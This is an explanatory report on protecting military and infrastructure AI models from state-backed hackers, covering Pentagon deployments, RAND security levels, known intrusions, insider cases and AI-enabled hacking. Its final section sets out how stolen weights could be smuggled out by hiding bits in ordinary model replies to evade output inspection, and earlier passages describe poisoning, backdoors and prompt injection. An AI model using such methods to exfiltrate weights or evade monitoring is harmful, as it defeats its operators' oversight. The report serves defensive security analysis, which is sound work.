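# Protecting AI models in military command and critical infrastructure from state-backed hackers

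## Models in command systems and infrastructure, and the attackers they face

Armed forces use AI models to sort the images, signals and reports that reach a headquarters. Companies that run power grids, waterworks and railways are starting to add models to the systems that control their equipment. Both uses give foreign governments a reason to attack the models. The attackers of most concern are advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-resourced hacking groups, usually state-backed, that enter a chosen network and stay hidden there for months or years. They might steal a model, copy it, feed it misleading inputs or change how it behaves. Defending against these attacks requires ordinary network security and newer research on how models fail even when no one has breached the network around them.

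### From a sensor to a commander

Command and control (C2) means the people, networks and software through which commanders direct forces. (Security engineers also use the term for the channel through which a hacker controls malware.) A C2 system gathers reports from sensors and units, keeps a shared picture of who is where, helps staff compare possible actions, and carries orders to units.

Suppose a surveillance drone films a lorry. An image-recognition model, on the drone or at a ground station, processes each frame. It returns a box around the vehicle, a label such as "missile launcher", and a score, say 0.83, for how well the image fits the label. Data-fusion software then tries to match this detection with others, perhaps a radar track, a radio transmission from the same valley and a satellite photograph from that morning. If they match, the software shows them as one object on the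 commander's map. A language model may then summarise the related intelligence reports in a paragraph, list the units within range and draft a few courses of action. Staff officers check the draft before the commander makes a decision and issues an order.

Each step uses the previous step's output. Fusion can catch a mistaken label, because data from other sources may not match it. But a mistake that gets past fusion reaches the commander as a symbol on a map and a confidently worded paragraph, several steps removed from the pixels and the 0.83. Real systems arrange these parts differently, and a single weapon may contain several of them. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, summarised in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), lists decision support, sensor fusion, pattern recognition, predictive maintenance and autonomous navigation.

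### What the US military runs in late 2026

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir built. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and intelligence fusion. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to an official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of that growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard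 also wants it (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

Where a commercial model may run depends on the data it will handle. The Defense Department grades cloud systems by Impact Level (IL). IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, IL6 covers data up to secret, and IL7 covers data classified above secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official term".

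GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025, operates at IL5. Staff use it to access commercial chatbots for planning, logistics and paperwork. Google's Gemini was the first available, and ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had announced ChatGPT's addition in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

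Counts of users vary. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure. The totals conflict unless officials were counting different things. On either count, a large part of the workforce uses the portal as routine office software.

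It is less clear which models are running on classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling the details. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation, and in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Federal News Network found no date for the models' arrival. In late September Mazol still spoke in the future tense about frontier models (the most advanced ones) on the secret and top-secret networks. The agreements are therefore stronger evidence of what the department intends to deploy than of what is running. One commercial model,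 Anthropic's Claude, was certainly on classified networks already. Military users reached it through Maven, but the department has since moved to drop it in a dispute over permitted uses.

### Weights, training and inference

A model is a function that turns an input *x* into an output *y* by means of a very long list of numbers *w*, its weights:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*)

For an image model, *x* is the brightness and colour of every pixel, and *y* is the label and score. For a language model, *x* is the text so far, and *y* is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the finished model, when *w* stays fixed and only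 *x* changes.

Training a model is expensive, but running it costs very little. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a trained model. Those models are old now, but the difference in cost explains why the weights are the main thing to protect. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying for the training, and without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but RAND thought an attacker might work that out from the structure of the weights.

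Three kinds of model matter for defence and infrastructure, and they differ in where the weights sit.

Large commercial models run in data centres, and their weights can fill terabytes of storage. Users normally reach these models over the internet. The military keeps its classified networks apart from the internet, so a model that serves those networks has to run inside them. Each such deployment puts a copy of the weights at another site.

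Other models are tuned (trained further) on military data such as intelligence reports or drone footage. Mazol said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-operated centres under the name "AI Arsenal". Tuned weights may well be more sensitive than the originals, since a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data.

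Drones, vehicles and plant equipment carry much smaller models, because battery power and patchy radio links rule out constant contact with a data centre. The weights are stored on the machine, so an enemy who recovers a crashed drone has both the model and the chip it runs on, and can examine them without a time limit.

### Operational technology

Plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. In a simple case, a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe, and a controller compares the reading with a set value and opens or closes a valve. A model added to this loop might forecast demand, flag a bearing that is about to fail, or recommend a new set value. If the controller or operator acts on a bad output from the model, it can trip a breaker or overfill a tank.

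These networks are already vulnerable. RAND cited a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure, and concluded that the security rules and resources for those sectors do not reliably keep foreign states out.

### How an APT intrusion unfolds

An intrusion of this kind usually begins when the group gains a foothold, perhaps through a deceptive email, a stolen password, a supplier's compromised software, a recruited employee, or a zero-day (a software flaw the maker does not yet know about). The first machine is rarely the one the group wants, so the intruders collect passwords and privileges and move from system to system. They then stay for a long time, learning how the network runs and often using the administrators' own tools to avoid notice. Finally, they move data out of the owner's network (exfiltration)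 or alter or destroy something inside it.

RAND wrote that most APTs persist for years before discovery, but the study it cites is about the lifespan of zero-day flaws, so the claim is better read as a rough guide than as a measurement. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, any tally of publicly known cases understates the danger.

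A group that wants a model's weights tries to reach the servers that hold them. A saboteur needs write access as well as read access, for instance to the training data store or the system that sends updated models to vehicles. Some attacks on models need no intrusion. Anyone who can place an object in front of a camera controls part of the input *x*, and anyone with an account can collect pairs of inputs *x* and outputs *y*.

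### Grades of attacker and levels of protection

State-backed hacking ranges from routine phishing campaigns to operations that take years. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to thwart attackers of the same-numbered grade.

| Attacker grade | Typical operations | Aim of the matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attempts by more experienced ones | SL1: likely to thwart amateur attempts |
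| OC2 | Professional individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted work | SL2: likely to thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in standard operations | SL4: likely to thwart most such operations |
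| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

Grades apply to operations rather than groups, so a skilled team's operation counts as OC2 when it goes after many targets broadly and as something higher when its government names a target. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. At the upper end, an OC5 operation has the equivalent of 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on one target with up to $1 billion.

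The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the levels below it, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the same five definitions and adds a parallel scale for the know-how behind models, which is harder to protect because people also carry it in their heads. On both scales the levels are cumulative, and isolation and staff vetting become stricter at higher levels.

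The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed about 30 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. "SL4" is therefore a reasoned estimate and does not correspond to any measured failure rate. It also covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of a frontier model's weights.

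### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers divide what they protect into three properties, and theft touches only one of them.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain the model and its data. An attacker can break it by stealing *w*, or by sending the model many inputs and training a second model on its outputs (distillation). The copy may be useful in itself, or the attacker may use it as a surrogate model for preparing other attacks.

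Integrity means that the model behaves as its owner intends. An attacker can break it through the input *x* or the weights *w*. An adversarial example is an input changed so that a model misreads it. For instance, a pattern on a lorry's roof can make a model label a launcher as a bus. The counterpart for language models is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. To corrupt the weights, an attacker can plant data in the training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants (poisoning), or edit the stored weights directly. Either method can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

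RAND deliberately left integrity and availability out of its scope, so a model with SL5 protection could still misclassify the lorry. But a breach of confidentiality can later lead to a breach of integrity, because an attacker who has stolen *w* can calculate which small changes to *x* will alter *y*. An attacker without *w* has to guess or rely on a surrogate model.

Availability means that the model works when people need it. An attacker can overload the servers, cut the link to them or delete the weights. Making the model so unreliable that its operators switch it off has much the same effect. The harm depends on what operators can use instead. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the AI chief's count that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Staff who no longer have those systems will find an outage harder to work around.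 Power stations and waterworks face a stricter version of this problem because their processes have to keep running even if the model stops.

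## Why a state would target a deployed model, and what state hackers have done

A foreign government could want to acquire the abilities of a model that an army or a power company relies on, learn what the model gets wrong, or extract secrets from its tuning data. It could also want a way to spoil the model's output or shut the model down, to be held in reserve for a crisis. Stolen abilities lose value faster than the other gains, though their theft gets most of the attention.

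### What a state could gain

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called trained models the "crown jewels" of the companies that build them. Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She argued that a thief avoids the cost of training, the months of research and the need for an expert team, and can then modify the model freely. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported a warning from US agencies about distillation. Distillation yields less than stealing the model itself, because it speeds up parts of a rival's work without reproducing the whole model.

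Officials in Washington already treat access to the strongest models as a matter of national security. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its latest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The department did not disclose its concern at the time, but it later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Warner's office thought the department had handled the matter badly.

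Knowing a model's mistakes is also useful, because a state can exploit them without touching the model again. Take the image-recognition model that labels a lorry in a drone's video as a missile launcher with a score of 0.83, and suppose the software passes on only detections that score above 0.6. An army with its own copy of the model can test which camouflage keeps its launchers below 0.6 before it sends them anywhere, whereas an army without one has to judge from whether its launchers get bombed. Similarly, someone with a copy of a language model that summarises intelligence can find out which kinds of report it tends to leave out.

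It is uncertain how much training data a thief could recover from a model tuned on drone footage or intelligence reports. But even without recovering any, a thief can learn from an image model's list of labels which vehicles the military wants to find, and can guess from its error rates which of those vehicles had few pictures in the training data.

If a government corrupted or disabled a model in peacetime, the operators would have time to notice and repair the damage, so it would do better to gain write access and wait for a conflict. Commanders who had planned around the model would then lose it, or lose confidence in it, when they had least time to rebuild an older way of working. The June shutdown gives some idea of how fast users can lose a model. It wasn't an attack, but customers across the world lost two models within hours of a single order.

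These gains vary across the kinds of model that armed forces and infrastructure operators use. The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has measured the gains.

| Possible gain | Large commercial model | Model tuned on military data | Small model on a drone or in a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability without the training cost | High | High if the underlying model is a strong one | Low, because small models are cheap to train |
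| Knowledge of what the model misses | Moderate, because anyone with an account can already study the public version | High | High, and a crashed drone may supply it |
| Sensitive data from tuning | Low | High | Some, such as the list of targets it recognises |
| Power to corrupt or disable it in a crisis | High where staff have no substitute | High | Narrow for one machine, wide if a false update reaches a whole fleet |

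### How quickly the gains fade

The main objection to the strategic-asset argument is that a stolen model goes stale. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the best closed models by months rather than years. A thief's advantage is therefore the lead over what is available for nothing. If the stolen model is *L* months ahead of the best free one, and the theft, transfer and set-up take *d* months, the advantage lasts

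*L* − *d* months.

If a stolen model is six months ahead of the free alternative and the thief is delayed by two months, the thief gets four months' use of a better model. A six-month delay leaves no advantage. The thief also needs enough advanced chips to run the model, and a government short of chips can't run it for millions of people.

This objection is good but limited. It fits another point in Toner's testimony, that Chinese AI researchers are genuinely innovative and policy should not assume their progress rests solely on theft. But a few months with a model that is good at finding software flaws could give hackers a stock of flaws that stays useful for years, and a team of hackers needs far fewer chips than a national chatbot does. A group that keeps its access can also steal the next version. Developers also have unreleased software. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns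 Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes US officials' disclosure that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. No free model offers a substitute for that yet, so *L* may be larger than a comparison of public models suggests.

The objection barely applies to the other gains. Suppose a drone fleet uses the same recognition model for three years. By the third year the model is obsolete and nobody would steal it for its abilities. But it still determines which lorries appear on the commander's map, so knowing its blind spots is as useful to an enemy as it was on the first day, and perhaps more so, since the enemy has had longer to test its camouflage. That knowledge stays useful for as long as the model is in service, even if better models exist elsewhere. Similarly, a hidden change to the weights lasts until someone finds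 it or replaces the model.

Frequent updates would shorten that period but might not end it, because a new version trained on much the same pictures may well share the old one's weaknesses. An attacker who controls the update process can also alter each new version. A better reason to doubt the value of a stolen copy is that the attacker can't be sure it matches the version in the field, or that other sensors won't catch what the camera misses. A general who relies on the copy still has to risk real launchers. Jamming and decoys work without any theft, and may be a more sensible investment for a less capable state.

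### The developer's copy or the military's

A large commercial model on a classified network has at least two copies, one with the developer and one with the military, and a thief who wants its abilities needs only one. The developer's copy looks easier to reach. The developer's researchers have to run, change and retrain models every day, so many people and machines need some access, and the company's offices and networks are connected to the outside world. The military's copy is on a network cut off from the internet, among staff with security clearances.

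In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. Mehta writes that Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. Rosen thought stronger isolation and tighter limits on staff access could slow development, which helps explain why the companies have not simply adopted them.

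The military's copy can be breached even if it is isolated. In 2008 malware from an infected flash drive spread to classified networks at US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Each new site that holds the weights also adds administrators and suppliers whom an attacker might exploit. Still, a sensible attacker who wanted a commercial model's abilities would probably start with the developer.

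Where a state would attack depends on which model it is after and whether it wants to copy or alter it. A version tuned on secret data exists only on the networks of the government and the contractors who work on it, so an attacker would not find it on the developer's servers. The easiest way to get a drone's model may be to recover a downed drone. The military receives its base models from the developer, so a change that an intruder made to the developer's copy could reach the classified network with the next delivery, even if the defence department had secured that network perfectly.

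### Intrusions on the public record

The best evidence that a state would break into a system and wait comes from a campaign that had nothing to do with AI models. Microsoft and several Western governments exposed the Chinese group behind it, Volt Typhoon, in May 2023. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI confirmed that the group had compromised the office networks of multiple American operators in communications, energy, transport and water. They had found signs that the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. The hackers relied largely on stolen credentials and the administrators' own tools, so they left little malware to find. The security company Dragos found that the group had been inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days.

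The intrusions are confirmed, but the three agencies inferred their purpose. They judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to move from office networks into operational technology, where it could disrupt physical processes in a crisis. They based this mainly on the hackers' behavior and choice of victims, many of which held little worth spying on. China denies the charge. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the Americans present took as a tacit admission. This is some evidence for the assessment, but it comes from the American side. If the assessment is right, China has already spent years on the kind of advance preparation that sabotaging a model would require.

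State hackers have also reached companies that build and host AI, including Microsoft, one of the eight companies with agreements to supply AI for secret networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and Microsoft suffered two notable ones within a year. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen signing key to forge logins and read mail at about 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still did not know how the hackers had got the key. From late November 2023, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account and then read the mail of Microsoft's senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft said in March 2024 that the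 same group had since got into some of its source code. Neither intrusion is known to have exposed a model's weights.

The known intrusions at AI companies are smaller, and states were not clearly behind all of them. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology, which Toner counts as theft of algorithmic secrets. The New York Times, which revealed the breach a year later, reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known tie to a government. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had tried to phish its employees. Fortune (2024) covered the disclosure and noted that China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

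Suppliers have been an easier way in. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. Bloomberg then reported that a small group had used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission. According to Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), a second-hand account, the group guessed the model's online location from details exposed in the Mercor breach, and one member already had some access through contract work. The reported incident was unauthorised use of the model, a much smaller loss than theft of its weights.

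According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to be true a year later. A leading model's weights are hard to move unnoticed, but victims might not know about a theft or might keep quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't show that none has happened.

### Insiders

Some of the clearest cases involve insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of taking large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. Toner told the senators that Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips. The case shows that an employee could remove such files over a long period, even at one of the world's most experienced security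 companies. However, the files were designs and documents, which are far easier for an employee to copy than several terabytes of weights.

A more recent case is still an accusation. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is charged with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room at the company, according to Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed the engineer. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors pointed to frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and that a judge at first refused bail because of the flight risk. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug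 in office* (2026). By late November Alfozan was out on bond, and the defence lawyer was looking forward to contesting the case, according to Combs' *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Royal and military contacts do not prove that a government ordered anything. If the charge is true, the device targeted conversations, which encrypting the model's weights does not protect.

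*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports two further signs of pressure on staff. One is a criminal charge against a Russian accused of stalking employees of Palantir, which makes Maven. The other is in Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing. The company wrote that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, that it expects more of them, and that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies have a legal motive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so Anthropic's statement that it has already received false applications is stronger evidence than its warning about possible pressure on staff.

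### What Congress heard about espionage

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, several former officials argued that American counterintelligence has fallen behind. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies" as well as government agencies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, blamed years of counterterrorism work that drew resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that many US states are poorly equipped to track Chinese espionage.

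Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies are now targets and criticised the Trump administration for easing restrictions on chip exports to China. The two concerns are connected because a thief's access to chips determines how much use it gets from a stolen model.

*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reports no new case of theft from an AI company in the testimony it covers. The experienced witnesses gave their judgement of what China would want, and they were asking for more resources. They also described a real gap. The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

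The NSA has since gone further than the witnesses. In a December statement, it said that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency sees intelligence that outsiders do not, so its statement is stronger evidence than a former official's. But the NSA named no incident, and it issued the statement partly to rebut reports that it was slowing down technology.

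### Mythos and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The remark seemed to show that the military's own networks were much less secure than anyone had admitted.

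Rudd was describing an authorised exercise in which testers looked for weaknesses in government networks, and Warner used it to argue for faster testing of models before their release. People soon repeated Warner's remark as if a rogue model had attacked the government. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, had quoted Warner accurately but complained that the quotation lost its context as it spread on social media, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

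An unnamed US official then gave a weaker version of the result. The official said in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that the tests had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a weakness such as a programming error or a careless setting, and an attacker may need to combine several to succeed. A model that starts from an account on a classified network also skips the hardest part of a real attack, and public reports do not establish how much access Mythos had. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

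More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives, in a letter asking the administration to lift its June order, called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted access to the models back, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. Their point should still worry defenders, because it means that rival and freely available models can do much of the same work. The Next Web (2026) was cautious about Warner's wording but treated the underlying ability as beyond dispute. In earlier evaluations, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years.

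The official's version is probably safer to rely on, but even it weakens the assumption that a classified network protects a model just by being separate. An intruder who got inside, perhaps with an insider's help, could expect an AI model to find the next weakness quickly.

### How AI changes which attackers count as capable

RAND grades attackers by their skill, staff, money and time. AI agents cheaply supply some of the skill and staff, so a group can now attempt software intrusions that once needed a larger or better-trained team.

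Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat-intelligence group, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that a criminal group had used an AI model to help find a zero-day flaw and turn it into a working attack (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw before the criminals could use it on a large scale. It was the only confirmed case of its kind that Google had seen. Joyce inferred that states had been doing significant research of the same sort, and she expected that other AI-developed zero-days were already in use. Her inference about states is reasonable, since they have more money and better hackers than the criminals did, but it was still unconfirmed in June.

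Google had observed state-linked groups using AI in other ways. A suspected Chinese group used an agent to map the networks of Asian technology companies, and the agent switched between tools without human direction. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse exploits, and built up a collection that Joyce thought would be impractical to manage without AI. Attackers got good results in such work without the newest models, by combining weaker ones with purpose-built software that fed them tasks and ran their output.

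In the same testimony, Joyce considered frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said that attackers were instead targeting the software around them, such as the libraries and connectors that link a model to other programs. Google sells such models, so it has an interest in that view. The testimony suggests that the code connecting the Maven command system to its language models deserves as much scrutiny as the models do.

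In September, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in shows that a serious intrusion may now take only a few people. RAND associates leading states with far larger teams, and OpenAI was among the companies with most reason to expect an attack. The three were specialists, so the episode is better evidence that AI makes skilled hackers more capable than that it replaces skill.

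AI improves some of an attacker's capabilities more than others. A criminal gang with excellent AI agents still can't easily place an employee inside a laboratory, intercept a hardware shipment or rely on a government to protect it from arrest. The most capable states keep those advantages. AI therefore makes the most difference to attacks through software and to groups in the lower and middle grades. A network that could hold off criminals in 2024 may now face criminals whose software attacks are more like those of a state-sponsored team at that time. Its protection would then rank lower on RAND's scale even though its defences hadn't changed.

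Defenders have the same tools, and the Mythos exercise was an attempt to find flaws before an enemy did. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the same hearing as Joyce that recent models' hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend, so defenders had some warning. But finding a flaw helps only once someone has fixed it. In August more than 100 signatories of an open letter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that companies had only a short time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Organisations that patch slowly have the least time to spare. Staff on a classified network have to bring in and test each fix by hand, and a power station may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to install one.

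## Stealing the weights

To steal a model's weights, an intruder has to reach a machine that holds them, read them, and get a copy out before anyone intervenes. A large commercial model fills terabytes, so getting the copy out may well be the hardest part. A drone's recognition model can take up no more storage than a few photographs, so its size does not protect it.

### Ways to reach the weights

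RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that set out the five attacker grades, lists 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights). Two copy a model through its answers, without a break-in. Most of the others exploit software flaws, stolen credentials, insiders, suppliers, physical access or side channels.

A software flaw can let an intruder run code on a machine inside the network. AI developers are especially exposed because their tools are new, change quickly and depend on a lot of outside code. In January 2024, for example, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights.

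An intruder with a stolen password or login token looks like a legitimate user and can try to gain wider privileges. The main copy of the weights may be well guarded, but backups, files left over from training and researchers' temporary copies often aren't. In May 2025 some researchers still had weights on their laptops, according to Thiergart's *Security* (2025), a talk by the co-leader of a task force working out how AI companies could reach SL5.

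An attacker can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an agent hired. A less direct route is through a supplier. In December 2022 someone slipped a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a toolkit that most AI developers use, and the package copied sensitive data from machines that installed it. Physical attacks range from posing as a cleaner to an armed raid. An attacker can also work out what data a chip is handling from side channels, which are physical by-products of computing such as power consumption, radio emissions or timing.

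RAND asked its specialists how likely a single operation of each grade would be to succeed with each vector, and turned their answers into scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Route | Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Known flaw that the target has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
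| Software flaws | Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Credentials | Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neglected copies | Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Insiders | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Insiders | Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
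| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical access | Defeating security hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Isolated networks | Digital access across the gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels | Power, radio and other emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A top-priority state operation (OC5) has a better than 80% chance of success with 20 of the 38 attack vectors. A standard state operation (OC4) has that chance with nine, and a criminal syndicate or insider (OC3) with two.

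RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, plus any particular defence that the attack is meant to beat. An attack succeeds if it helps the thief towards the weights, so a score of 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of stealing the model. But a state can try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five works. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the target, which makes later ones harder.

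The specialists broadly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about much else, particularly side channels and whether states hold large stocks of zero-days. RAND describes each score as a rough "center of mass" of their opinions.

The ratings also date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and flaws in AI software, but not finding zero-days. AI models have since made zero-days much cheaper to find, so the score of 2 for professional hackers is probably too low now. There is less reason to change the scores for bribery and break-ins.

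### Getting terabytes out unseen

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) calculates how long an intruder who has reached the server and can read the weights would need to smuggle them out. It assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, about the size that outsiders attribute to GPT-4. The weights total 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes.

A data centre's connection can easily carry 3.6 terabytes of weights, but an intruder would struggle to hide the transfer because a chatbot's normal output is small. Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which is 2.4 × 10¹³ bits a day for the entire service. Sending the weights out in one day would more than double the outgoing traffic.

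In their scenario the defender also inspects outgoing data and blocks anything that doesn't look like an ordinary answer. The intruder therefore opens accounts under false names, asks the model ordinary questions, and hides pieces of the weights in the replies. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography. If a sentence would read equally well with "big" or "large", for instance, the choice between them can carry one bit. The time needed, in days, is

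*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where

- *M* is the size of the model in bits;
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression (1 for no compression, 1/32 for a copy one thirty-second as large);
- *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day;
- *N* is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day;
- *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

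If the defender has the same probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, the chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − *p*)^*T*

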